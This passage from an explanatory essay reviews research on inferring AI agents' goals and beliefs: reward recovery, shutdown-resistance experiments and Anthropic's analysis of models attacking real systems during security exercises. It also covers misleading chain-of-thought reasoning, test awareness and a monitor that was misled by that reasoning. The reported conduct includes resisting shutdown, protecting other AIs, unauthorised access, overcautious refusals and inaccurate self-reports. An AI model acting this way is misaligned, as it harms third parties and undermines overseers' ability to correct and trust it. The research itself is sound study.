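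This assumption is too weak to rule out any decision, however good the data. It allows Y\* to be 1 for every patient whose measured outcome is bad, so the AI might regard either treatment as a complete success. The observer also needs an upper limit on how often Y\* is 1 when Y is 0. Suppose that limit is 10 per cent, and that 90 per cent of training patients had a reading of 1, with the same success rates among them as before. The AI's expected success is then at least 81 per cent for treatment 1 and at most 59.5 per cent for treatment 0, so the observer can rule out treatment 0 without knowing exactly what the AI pursues.

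### Does a trained network have a world model?

Bellot and colleagues use a causal model to represent the agent's behaviour and make no claim about what is inside the network. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers use "world model" for many different things, and even a plain policy can be seen as containing one implicitly. The assumption that an agent has a world model is easy to satisfy in that loose sense, but predicting the agent's choices in a new environment requires a model that also determines what the agent would do there.

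*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment if it performs well enough on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals. The paper also gives an algorithm for extracting this model from the agent's policy. The model becomes more accurate as the agent improves or handles more complex goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents and to agents that choose partly at random, although an observer recovers a poorer model from random choices.

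The investigator in these proofs sets the agent's goal and infers its beliefs from how the agent pursues it. The flower-bed robot takes no instructions and has only ever had one task, so the theorems don't show that it has a world model. If it detours out of habit, it may have no expectation about the short route.

Grounding is also least plausible for the actions that matter most here. A robot that stopped crossing flower beds early in training knows the long route well but has had little chance to learn what happens in the beds. Bellot and colleagues allow for small errors in the agent's beliefs. If the probabilities may be wrong by up to 0.1 in total, their estimates of the limits in the medical example fall to −0.55 and −0.88. A robot that believes a harmless strip of soil has a 50 per cent chance of keeping it from the door is wrong by much more than 0.1.

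### Are the worst cases typical?

The limits cover every world model that fits the data, however strange. In the second medical model, treatment 1 works for every patient whose reading is naturally 1 and for none whose reading is 1 because of the drug. An AI could believe this, but few observers would expect it to. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show which models are likely, and contrast these results with work by Bengio and others that assigns each theory a probability.

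Suppose an observer considers every success rate among the unseen 60 per cent of patients equally likely, independently for the two treatments. The probability that the AI prefers treatment 1 is then 78 per cent. The observer still can't rule out a preference for treatment 0, but has a useful forecast, at least if the assumption about the unseen patients is reasonable.

The theory also requires the agent to work out its best decision again for the new environment, which a trained network usually doesn't do. If nobody tells the medical AI about the second drug, it will see a reading of 1 and give treatment 1, as it did in training. Its choice is then easy to predict, even though it's hard to predict what, if anything, it believes about the drug.

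Designers who have the network and a good simulator don't need to calculate limits on what the network will do in a new garden, because they can simulate the garden and watch. The limits are more useful for places they can't simulate, such as a real garden whose soil behaves in ways nobody has measured.

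## Do these methods work on language-model agents?

A language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. When engineers connect it to other software, it can also act by writing commands that a computer carries out. Its state is all the text in its input, its action is the next piece of text, and its trajectory is a whole conversation or task. In principle, the methods for simpler agents still apply, although language-model agents often work in places that nobody can fully simulate, such as a company's live computer network.

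In practice, nobody can list a language model's possible trajectories the way one can list two routes through a garden. Developers also train the model in stages, first to predict enormous amounts of text, then to imitate good answers, and only then with reinforcement learning. In that last stage the reward often comes from a reward model, a separate network that scores answers roughly as human judges would. Outsiders usually can't see the reward model, so they can't compare the language model's behaviour with the reward that trained it, the way the flower-bed designers compared b with 1. Unlike the robot, though, a language model can give reasons in words.

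### Comparing a model before and after

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, infer the hidden reward by comparing a model with its own earlier version, from just before reinforcement learning. Developers usually reward high scores but also penalise the model for drifting away from that earlier version. The best policy under this arrangement is

π_E(τ|x) = π₀(τ|x) × exp(R(x, τ)/β) / Z(x),

where x is the prompt, τ the answer, π₀ the earlier model, π_E the trained one and β the strength of the penalty. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the maximum-entropy formula from inverse reinforcement learning, with the earlier model's habits as the starting point. Suppose β is 1, and training made one answer to a prompt four times as likely and another half as likely. The reward for the first answer must then be higher by log 8, or about 2.1.

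Beigi and colleagues assume that the investigator can collect answers from both models but can't see the reward or the training records. They show a new network five answers to the same prompt, one from the trained model and four from the earlier one, and adjust the network until it gives the trained model's answer the highest score. Z(x) cancels out because all five answers share a prompt. For the same reason, scores can't be compared between prompts, because adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt wouldn't change how those answers compare with each other.

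To check the method, they trained Llama-2-7B, a small open model, on five known reward models and tried to recover each one. They then retrained the earlier model on the recovered reward and had GPT-4 choose between its answers and the original trained model's. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean that GPT-4 chose each model's answers equally often.

| Reward model | Rank correlation with recovered reward | Pairs of answers ranked alike | Overlap in top tenth of answers | Win rate after retraining |
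|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 91.4% | 48.5% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 93.2% | 49.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 90.8% | 47.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 92.5% | 48.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 88.9% | 45.8% |

The win rates show that the recovered rewards produce similar behaviour, but many wrong rewards could do the same. The rank correlations are better evidence about the reward itself. Beigi and colleagues accept that several rewards can fit the same policy, and aim only to find one that explains the change in behaviour.

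Beigi and colleagues also used the recovered reward to look for reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model, such as a bias towards long answers. They split each score into contributions from many small features of the answer by applying a sparse autoencoder to the recovered reward, not to the language model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that redescribes another network's activity as a sum of a few recognisable parts. The team then took known examples of hacking and picked out the features that contributed unusually heavily to the scores. For overlong answers they found 22 features, covering elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and padded lists. For overcautious answers they found 19, mostly stock refusals, hedging and safety phrases.

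The combined contribution of these features was higher for a random hacked answer than for a random ordinary one 86 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of hacking. The equivalent figures were 68 to 72 per cent for the reward model's own score and 58 to 79 per cent for simple rules of thumb. When Beigi and colleagues penalised the features and retrained the model, its refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent, and its refusals of harmful ones rose slightly. This is good evidence that the features affect the model's behaviour. But the method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples, so it finds the kinds of hacking people already know about.

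Reward hacking also differs from the flower-bed robot's detour, because a model that pads its answers is closely following a faulty reward, while the robot departs from its reward. All five reward models in the test clearly affected behaviour. It is less clear how well the method would work on a policy that had learned a stand-in for the reward, like the CoinRun agent that ran right. If the stand-in and the reward favour the same answers to every prompt in the sample, the comparison can't separate them. The comparison also detects only what reinforcement learning changed. If the robot had already avoided flowers before the last stage of training, and that stage didn't change the habit, the recovered reward would show no aversion to flowers.

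### How kind, and how honest?

Companies rarely release the earlier version of a model. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) needed only a model's answers to multiple-choice questions, because they used a formula that psychologists had developed to explain politeness in people.

In a typical question, someone asks a friend how their cake tasted. The prompt gives the friend's true opinion, from one to five stars, and eight possible replies, such as "not amazing". The formula gives each reply u a probability proportional to

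exp(α[ω_inf U_inf(u) + ω_soc U_soc(u) + ω_pre U_pre(u)]).

U_inf measures how informative the reply is, as the logarithm of the probability that the listener works out the true rating. U_soc measures kindness, as the average number of stars the listener will infer. U_pre measures how well the reply makes the speaker look as honest or as kind as they want to look. The ω terms are the weights on these three measures, and a higher α means fewer random choices.

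The flower-bed calculation also works here, with stars in place of steps. Suppose the cake deserves one star. A listener who hears "terrible" infers one star with probability 0.9 and expects 1.1 stars. A listener who hears "not amazing" infers one star with probability 0.3 and expects 2.3 stars. "Not amazing" therefore scores 1.2 higher on kindness and about 1.1 lower on informativeness. If appearances don't matter, a speaker prefers "not amazing" when the weight on kindness is more than about 0.92 times the weight on informativeness.

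A language model might choose "not amazing" because it understands the phrase differently, so Murthy and colleagues measured each model's understanding separately. They asked the model whether a friend with a given opinion thought the cake was amazing, terrible and so on, and used the answers in the formula. Few of the other methods separate an agent's beliefs from the weights they infer this carefully.

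The estimated weights moved in the expected direction when the researchers told models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to be informative or to make the listener feel good. The same instructions have a smaller effect on people. Without such instructions, even a little reasoning before answering raised the models' estimated score by 0.23 on a scale from 0 (wanting to look kind) to 1 (wanting to look informative).

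When told to make the listener feel good, the models had a high weight on appearances but low weights on both informing the listener and being kind. Murthy and colleagues suggest that this pattern of weights represents sycophancy. They have not yet applied the method to models deliberately trained to flatter, which would be a fairer test of that interpretation.

They also followed eight training runs, combining two starting models, two sets of human or synthetic feedback and two training algorithms. Most of the change in the weights came in the first quarter of training, and the starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback or the algorithm. A before-and-after comparison like *IR3* would not show the starting model's influence, since both versions share that model.

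The formula fits the models' choices better than random weights do, with a squared error of 0.03 against 0.06, but this is a weak test. Psychologists chose the formula's three considerations to describe people. Fitting it to a language model that only gave the most common reply in similar stories from its training data would also produce weights for honesty and kindness.

### Thirty-six assigned characters

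Starace and Soule (2026), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, asked how much an observer could recover if experimenters chose an agent's values. They told Llama 3.1-8B, another small model, to play characters exploring a dungeon that a program described in text. In the main experiment, the dungeon was a 10-by-10 grid of rooms.

Each character had one of four motivations: wealth, safety, exploration or speed. It also had one of nine "belief systems", which combine good, neutral or evil with lawful, neutral or chaotic, as in Dungeons & Dragons. These are moral outlooks, not beliefs about what the agent's actions will cause. Together, the motivations and outlooks make 36 profiles.

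Objects in the rooms tested motivation. For example, a heavy golden idol should attract a character that wants wealth and put off one in a hurry. Encounters, such as an official offering the character corrupt power, tested moral outlook. After filtering, Starace and Soule had 10,338 games containing about 1.2 million action sequences. They trained classifiers on 70 per cent of the games and kept 15 per cent for the final test.

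| What the classifier had to identify | Options | Accuracy by guessing | Best accuracy | Information recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 4 | 25% | 98–100% | 1.95 of 2.00 bits |
| Moral outlook | 9 | 11% | 34% | 0.52 of 3.17 bits |

The classifier also identified the whole profile about 34 per cent of the time, so nearly all the errors came from the moral outlook. More evidence hardly helped. When Starace and Soule raised the share of rooms with a moral test from 30 to 81 per cent and added the questions that the agent asked about its surroundings, the accuracy of one type of classifier rose only from 19.2 to 23.0 per cent. The 34 per cent came from a different type.

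Chaotic evil characters were the easiest to recognise, at 59 per cent, and lawful neutral ones the hardest, at 23 per cent. Betraying a stranger fits fewer outlooks than helping one, which a character may do out of compassion, duty, respect for the rules or a wish to keep things in balance.

The near-perfect result for motivation is weak evidence that the method could explain an unfamiliar policy. The motivations came from a prompt, not from training. The classifier chose from four motivations it had seen many times, whereas the flower-bed designers had no list containing the right answer. The experimenters also designed the objects to separate those four motivations, and kept only games in which the agent scored at least 0.7 out of 1 for acting in character.

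The labels themselves may be inaccurate, because they record what Starace and Soule asked for, which may not be what the agent did. In one game, a warden offered a chaotic evil character power over helpless prisoners. The character reported the abuse, saying that the prisoners' sobs sounded urgent, and scored 0.9 for staying in character. Starace and Soule think that Llama's safety training may explain such choices. If so, some of the classifier's mistakes about moral outlook are partly due to inaccurate labels.

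The classifiers' accuracy also depended on which language model played the game. On games by three other models, it fell to between 59 and 64 per cent for motivation and between 11 and 22 per cent for moral outlook. The moral-outlook classifier labelled 99 per cent of the games by the largest of the three as lawful good. A judge that wasn't told which model had played found that all three stayed in character about equally well, so poor role-play doesn't explain the drop. The classifiers had apparently learned something about one model's writing style as well as what its characters wanted.

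### Two unknowns and a changeable memory

An ordinary language-model agent has no assigned character to recover. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) explains why its beliefs and goals are harder to work out than an animal's. As with the flower-bed robot, an observer has to know or assume the goals to infer the beliefs, or the other way round. An observer can reasonably guess that an animal's goals come from hunger, fear, aggression or mating, and so can infer something about its beliefs from its actions. A language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain.

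The beliefs also change easily with the prompt. When Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, they found that identity hard to dislodge. When a prompt cast Gemini as a Secret Service guard protecting documents under the White House, it narrated its own posture and steady voice like a character in a novel. In such scenarios, telling it to stop role-playing almost always brought back its usual identity. A prompt can therefore change the beliefs a model appears to act on, or it can start the model role-playing, and one answer may not show which has happened.

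Reasons are also hard to infer from a plain conversation, because the model only makes statements. If a man says he is penniless and then buys a yacht, the purchase is better evidence of his finances than the statement. There is no such action to weigh against a chatbot's statements when it contradicts itself. Agents that run commands are easier to study in this respect, because their actions may conflict with what they write.

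Actions alone don't show whether a model is trying to deceive someone, either. Smith and colleagues mention a model that researchers trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice. It misleads Alice, but probably by reflex rather than to change what she believes. To tell the difference, an investigator has to vary the situation and see whether the model's behaviour changes with what the other person knows.

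### Why do some models resist being shut down?

Disputes about real models usually depend on such variations. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Palisade Research reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 language models. Several of them, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. The rate varied greatly between models and depended on how clearly the prompt told them to allow the shutdown. They were less likely to obey that instruction when it was in the system prompt, even though the system prompt contains standing instructions that usually carry more authority.

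In 2025, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested whether this behaviour came from a drive to survive and concluded that ambiguous instructions explained it better. In their version of the experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through maths problems until a notice warned that requesting the next one would shut down its machine. The prompt had told it to allow a shutdown, but also to finish the problems. Gemini requested the next problem at once in 84 per cent of 1,000 runs. Smith and colleagues recommend this work as an example of how to investigate a model's reasons.

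The researchers then stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, and explained how to comply. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. It did so again when the prompt added that a newer model would replace it and that its files would be wiped, which should have provoked a survival drive if it had one. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time. Under the original instructions, all three models complied every time if the shutdown came after they had finished the task.

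These tests are well chosen because they remove the conflict with the task but keep the threat to the model. Their results are strong evidence against a strong drive to survive. The model could still have a weak preference for staying on that is outweighed by a clear instruction, just as a robot with a mild aversion to flowers will cross a flower bed if the detour is long enough. Palisade's own clearer instructions reduced resistance but didn't always eliminate it, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda also found those wordings less effective in their set-up.

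Palisade also thinks the models were mainly trying to finish the task, so the two groups disagree less about the motive than about how far clearer instructions can fix the problem. That motive can still be dangerous, because almost any task is harder to finish after a shutdown. An agent with no interest in its own survival could therefore resist in many situations.

In another experiment, described by Fortune (2026), University of California researchers found that models acted to preserve other AI models. The researchers suggest that the models may be copying a human instinct to protect others, may have a general aversion to harming other agents, or may feel something like solidarity with other AIs. All three explanations predict the behaviour, and the work has not yet tested between them. A natural next step would be to see whether the models do as much to protect a person, or a program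 that isn't an AI.

### A false belief or recklessness?

The most detailed attempt to establish a language model's motives followed three real incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them.

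Anthropic first said that the models had attacked real systems because they mistakenly believed those systems were part of a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation and added a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It regretted making strong claims about belief "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, which favours whatever evidence lets the task continue, and to recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish the task.

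The argument for the change relies largely on altered situations. The researchers cut off the record of an incident shortly before an important decision, edited the evidence in it, and had the model continue from there many times. The table shows how often two of the models then acted against the outside system.

| Model | Change to the record | Acted before the change | Acted after it |
|---|---|---|---|
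| Claude Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the system was real | About 45% | About 45% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was real | About 45% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Stronger signs that the company was real | 69% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 69% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | An explicit ban from the operator | 69% | 0% |

With stronger signs that the system was real, Mythos 5 wrote that it might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent, but it attacked just as often. If the attacks were explained entirely by a false belief that the system wasn't real, weakening that belief should have reduced them. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the evidence piece by piece, judged 79 per cent of it to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had described only about 1 per cent of it that way.

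A model could write "this might be real" and still think it very unlikely. At one point, the researchers asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, and it answered 5 per cent. An agent that believed this would still have been accepting a 5 per cent chance of harming a stranger in order to win an exercise. The model did stop when the evidence left no doubt that the target was real, although in 22 per cent of those runs it looked for a simulated substitute. This pattern suggests that it gave possible harm some weight, but very little compared with finishing.

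Recklessness takes different forms in different models. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company, so it had no false belief about that to correct. It seems to have assumed that the exercise gave it permission, and its behaviour changed when the researchers undermined that assumption. Anthropic calls its conduct reckless because it almost never checked the assumption.

A third model, which Anthropic uses only internally, provides evidence about how strongly the task drove its behaviour. Its original target had shut down partway through, leaving it with nothing legitimate to attack. When researchers reran that part and told the model it could end a broken exercise without penalty, it ended the exercise within four turns every time. In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to abandon its exercise, but a fault prevented it. These models don't seem to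 have been aiming to do damage. Anthropic also found no sign that any of them hid what they had done, worked with other agents or pursued a goal beyond the exercise.

Habit may also have played a part. A reminder to leave outside systems alone stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of runs when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. An agent that was simply indifferent to the rule would have no reason to respond so differently to the two timings. Having already started seems to have made the model more likely to continue.

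None of this explains how training produced the behaviour. Anthropic found mild forms of biased reasoning in about 2 to 3 per cent of training episodes for most recent models, but the rate did not rise as training went on. The company suspects that models learned to push past limits from flawed exercises that rewarded cheating. Researchers trained a version of Claude to exploit such flaws, then tested it in a simulated attack based on another company's incident. It carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, while the eight standard models never did. This shows that rewarding cheating can have such an effect, but not that it caused these incidents. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate them separately.

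### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This often contains more detail about an agent's reasons than hundreds of trajectories without written reasoning could. If a model writes that it intends to deceive someone, Smith and colleagues consider that fairly clear evidence of deception. They add that the absence of such a statement is much weaker evidence of honesty, because a model may not write down everything that affects its choice.

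Anthropic paused the record of Mythos 5 at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, about 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged this possibility. By the time it carried out the plan, almost none did, although it had since seen more evidence. Telling the model that nobody supervising it would read the answer raised the share of answers acknowledging the possibility from 13 to 27 per cent.

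The wording of the question also mattered. Opus 4.7 said that it had permission in 75 per cent of its answers, but when the researchers asked who had given it permission, it conceded every time that it had no permission. These answers can't all be accurate reports of one settled belief. They could be dishonest, or the model may have no settled belief and work out a new answer to each question.

A better test of a stated reason is to change it and see whether the action changes. For Anthropic's internal model, researchers inserted a sentence into the reasoning at the point where the original run had recognised a real company and stopped. After a sentence stating that the surroundings were real, the model stopped in every run. After one stating that they were simulated, it never stopped, and after a neutral sentence it stopped in 14 per cent of runs. The inserted text therefore affected the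 action, though perhaps not only through the belief it expressed, since the model may treat an inserted sentence partly as an instruction. By contrast, evidence that changed what Mythos 5 wrote about its surroundings did not change its actions.

Stated reasons can also mislead an observer who would have understood the actions without them. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the model's reasoning, but about 1 per cent when it could read that reasoning, which described the surroundings as simulated.

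### When the agent suspects a test

Unlike the flower-bed robot, many language models can suspect that someone has changed their environment in order to study them. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when researchers were testing it, and Anthropic describes the rates of such awareness in the newer Mythos 5 as significant. Anthropic adds that the model doesn't always put this awareness into words, so searching its reasoning for the word "test" will miss some cases.

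Unrealistic scenarios make this more likely. When Smith and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro prompts from a well-known honesty test and asked what job their author probably had, it often said the author was an AI safety researcher. It rarely gave that answer for prompts from real users.

Suspecting a test can make a model behave worse, although people usually worry that it will make the model behave better. Anthropic rebuilt the kind of exercise that had gone wrong, this time with a simulated internet. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 31 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so only in runs where they had written, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The same behaviour could come from an agent that would never harm a real person or from one that convinces itself that its victims are imaginary.

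Researchers therefore can't assume that the harm rate in such a test will hold in real work. Suppose a model acts harmfully in 60 per cent of the runs it believes are simulations, and in no others. If it recognises half of its tests as simulations, it will do harm in 30 per cent of tests. If it mistakes 5 per cent of real tasks for simulations, it will do harm in 3 per cent of real tasks. Researchers can measure the 30 per cent, but the 3 per cent depends on how often the model makes that mistake in situations they didn't construct. The Mythos 5 incident suggests that the mistake becomes more common when the model has no other way to justify finishing the task.

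## Does looking inside the network settle what behaviour leaves open?

Anyone with a copy of a network can record every number it computes between receiving an observation and producing an action. Such a recording might show whether the flower-bed robot predicts that it will get stuck in soil, which nobody can tell from its route in ordinary gardens. But the recording can reveal a motive only if the robot has one, and it isn't obvious what it means for a neural network to have a motive.

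### What counts as having a goal?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed an answer called the intentional stance, which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. On this view, we are justified in attributing a goal to the system if doing so helps us predict its behaviour, whatever is going on inside. People already treat AI agents this way. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out, when an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

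MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. They start with a candidate utility function and assume noisy choices, so that an action's probability is proportional to exp(β × expected utility). For one decision with n options, the score is

max over β of E[log P_β(action)] − log(1/n).

E is an average over the agent's actual choices, and log(1/n) is what random guessing would score. The difference therefore measures how much better the utility function predicts the agent's choices than guessing does. In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese on its left or right. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, wanting cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. If it goes there 80 per cent of the time, the score is 0.19, and if it moves at random, the score is 0.

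Suppose the flower-bed robot faces its two gardens equally often, and takes the detour nine times in ten when it is 10 steps long and one time in ten when it is 14. A utility function with b = 4 scores 0.37, while the designers' own, with b = 1, scores 0.03. The robot could be pursuing something other than the reward, but a false belief could also explain the gap. A robot with b = 1 that believes there is a 60 per cent chance of soil keeping it from the door would make the same choices and get the same two scores. The formula uses the true consequences of each action, so an agent with a false belief can score badly on the goal it is pursuing.

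The measure also gives 0.69 to a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that adding a sign would distinguish the two mice.

If nobody knows the utility function, a program can search for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tried this on agents crossing a grid beside a cliff. As they enlarged the goal area from one square to four, the true reward function predicted an optimal agent's behaviour less and less well, because more ways of behaving would have earned the reward. The best-fitting utility function still predicted it well. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares fit its behaviour better than the true reward function.

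Any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for "wanting" to take its own actions, so the investigator has to decide before searching which outcomes could count as goals. MacDermott and colleagues accept this and treat the score as evidence relative to the chosen set of outcomes. A low score doesn't prove that the agent has no goal.

### Is the goal only in the observer's description?

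Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections concern behaviour. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse looking for cheese and a mouse wandering get the same score. If there is cheese, the mouse might want that piece, any piece, or just something to eat, and might want it now or later. With two mice, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out.

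The missing cheese is the least serious of these problems. A score of zero is reasonable if it means "no evidence", and the experimenter can put the cheese back. Experimenters can also separate a broad goal from a narrow one whenever they can build a situation where the two lead to different actions, as Langosco and colleagues did when they made the end wall in CoinRun permeable. They can't test every possible distinction, but they need to test only those that affect the predictions they care about. The problem of several agents is harder, but it doesn't arise for the flower-bed robot, which is alone in its garden.

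Rajcic and Søgaard are equally doubtful about looking for goals inside a network. Two networks can pursue the same goal through quite different computations, so a pattern that indicates the goal in one may not indicate it in the other. Part of a goal may also lie outside the network. For example, a mouse may represent only "something yellow" and still be searching for cheese, if looking for yellow things leads it to cheese.

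Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two simple sorting tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, but the experiment is weak evidence about agents because these networks sorted data points and never acted in an environment. The classifier also used only their fixed weights, whereas most researchers record a network's activity as it responds to particular inputs. If designers train and test their methods on the same robot, it doesn't matter that another robot might do the same thing differently.

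Rajcic and Søgaard's most general point is that, on Dennett's own view, several descriptions of an agent can be equally good, so a measurement describes how well the agent fits the model someone has chosen for it. This seems right, but there is still plenty to find out about the agent. "It avoids flowers" and "it follows walls" are both human descriptions, but they predict different routes in a garden with no wall, and the robot takes only one of them. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

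### Reading a signal and changing it

Researchers usually look for information inside a network with a probe, a small model that learns to predict something, such as where the flower bed is, from the network's internal activity. If the probe predicts accurately on new recordings, the activity contains that information in some form.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, explains that a probe may detect something that merely accompanies the property of interest, and that later parts of the network may ignore what the probe finds. A powerful enough probe can also score well by exploiting noise. Suppose the designers label soil "dangerous" and paths "safe", and a probe learns to distinguish them with 99 per cent accuracy using the robot's internal activity. The probe may be detecting only soil's brown colour. Any network that receives colour images is likely to carry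 that information, whether or not the robot treats soil as dangerous.

Intervening gives stronger evidence because the designers change the activity and check whether the action changes too. They could replace the activity that soil produces with the activity that a path produces, while keeping the camera image the same. If the robot then walks straight, something in the replaced activity was contributing to the left turn. The designers could not learn this by observing more runs in the original gardens.

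Probing a network's activity and intervening on it often give different results. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activity at the objects' positions changed the answer, although a probe could recover little about the count from it. In the last layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the activity at those positions, but replacing it no longer affected the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split a model's activity into features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed the output far more often than removing the same number that mattered only to the probe.

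The result of an intervention can also be ambiguous, because a part of the network can affect an action without representing anything an investigator would recognise. It may just pass on an intermediate result. Researchers therefore need a probe to suggest what a signal represents and an intervention to check that the policy depends on it.

### A foraging agent that seems to plan

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied an agent much as biologists study an animal, analysing its behaviour alongside recordings of its network. ForageWorld, their simulated world, is a 96-by-96 grid containing food, water and predators. The agent sees only the 9 by 11 cells around it, and its reward depends on keeping its health, food, water and energy above half. Each episode uses a new map.

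The agents first explored in widening loops from the starting point, then began returning directly to places where they had found food. The researchers fitted a statistical model to these return trips, much as others fit weights to trajectories. Agents preferred a patch if they had visited it recently, seen more cows there or eaten there less often, and they avoided patches where they had met more predators. Being near water made no difference. None of these preferences appears in the reward formula, although most plausibly help an agent survive.

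Such choices could come from a planned route or from a simple rule applied again at each step. In a later article with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) acknowledge that it is very hard to tell these apart from behaviour alone. They therefore looked at the agent's memory, a list of 512 numbers that the network updates at every step. A linear probe could use this memory to predict the agent's position 50 to 100 steps later, more accurately than a baseline that used only the average distance travelled. The probe could also recover past positions over a similar span.

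This is good evidence against an agent that merely reacts to what is in view, especially since agents without memory did much worse. It is weaker evidence of planning, because an agent that always headed for the last patch it had seen would also have a predictable future. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models, where readable information about later events may be anticipation or may simply help with the current prediction. A more direct test would be to alter the agent's memory so that the probe predicts a different destination, and see whether the agent goes there.

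The readable map also depended on how the researchers trained the agent. Besides the reward, they gave it the task of reporting its current position. When they removed that task, the probe did no better than chance, and the agents performed worse in large arenas. So if designers probe another robot for a map and find nothing, its training may never have encouraged it to keep one.

### A language model with the wrong map

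An agent that turns the wrong way may have the wrong goal or a wrong idea of where the goal is. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used internal evidence to separate these explanations in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square one move at a time on grids written out as text. The model could see the whole grid. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes.

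The model made more mistakes on larger and more obstructed grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the mistakes didn't come from a general preference for one direction, such as up.

The researchers then trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activity just before it began to reason. The probe labelled about 70 to 76 per cent of cells correctly. The maps were blurred, with several neighbouring cells marked as the goal, but the most likely goal cell was on average less than 2 steps from the real one. The researchers worked out which moves would have been best if the decoded maps had been accurate.

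| Obstacle density | Moves that were best on the real grid | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 1.0 (a maze with no loops) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Averaged over grid sizes, 57.9 per cent of the wrong moves made sense on the decoded map. A false belief is a reasonable explanation for those moves, so there is less need to suppose that the model was pursuing another goal. But this share was smallest in the mazes, where the model made the most mistakes. The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better overall than the decoded map did (87 against 83 per cent), which is odd if the model acts on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues suggest that this happened because they reduced a blurred map to a single goal cell. When they allowed several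 candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did, although allowing more positions also makes any move more likely to count as correct.

A second probe used the model's internal activity to predict its next ten moves together. The probe got the first move right 66 per cent of the time using activity from after the model had reasoned, compared with 42 per cent using activity from before. It was better at predicting the first five moves from the activity before reasoning, but even then it got all five right only 7 per cent of the time. Random guessing would get all five right about once in a thousand attempts, so the activity contained some information about later moves, though not a detailed route.

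Interventions did not confirm that the model used the information the probes had found. Replacing activity in a single layer, at the points where the probes had worked, had no effect. The model's moves changed only when the researchers replaced activity in every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it answers. Replacing all the activity where the model reads the grid is close to giving it a different grid, so that result reveals little about how the model represents the goal.

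The researchers also put a useless key in some grids. The model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Like the agent that collected keys it didn't need, the model might value keys or expect them to open something. The decoded maps showed only the agent, the goal, walls and open floor, so they couldn't show which explanation was right.

### Editing the goal signal in a maze

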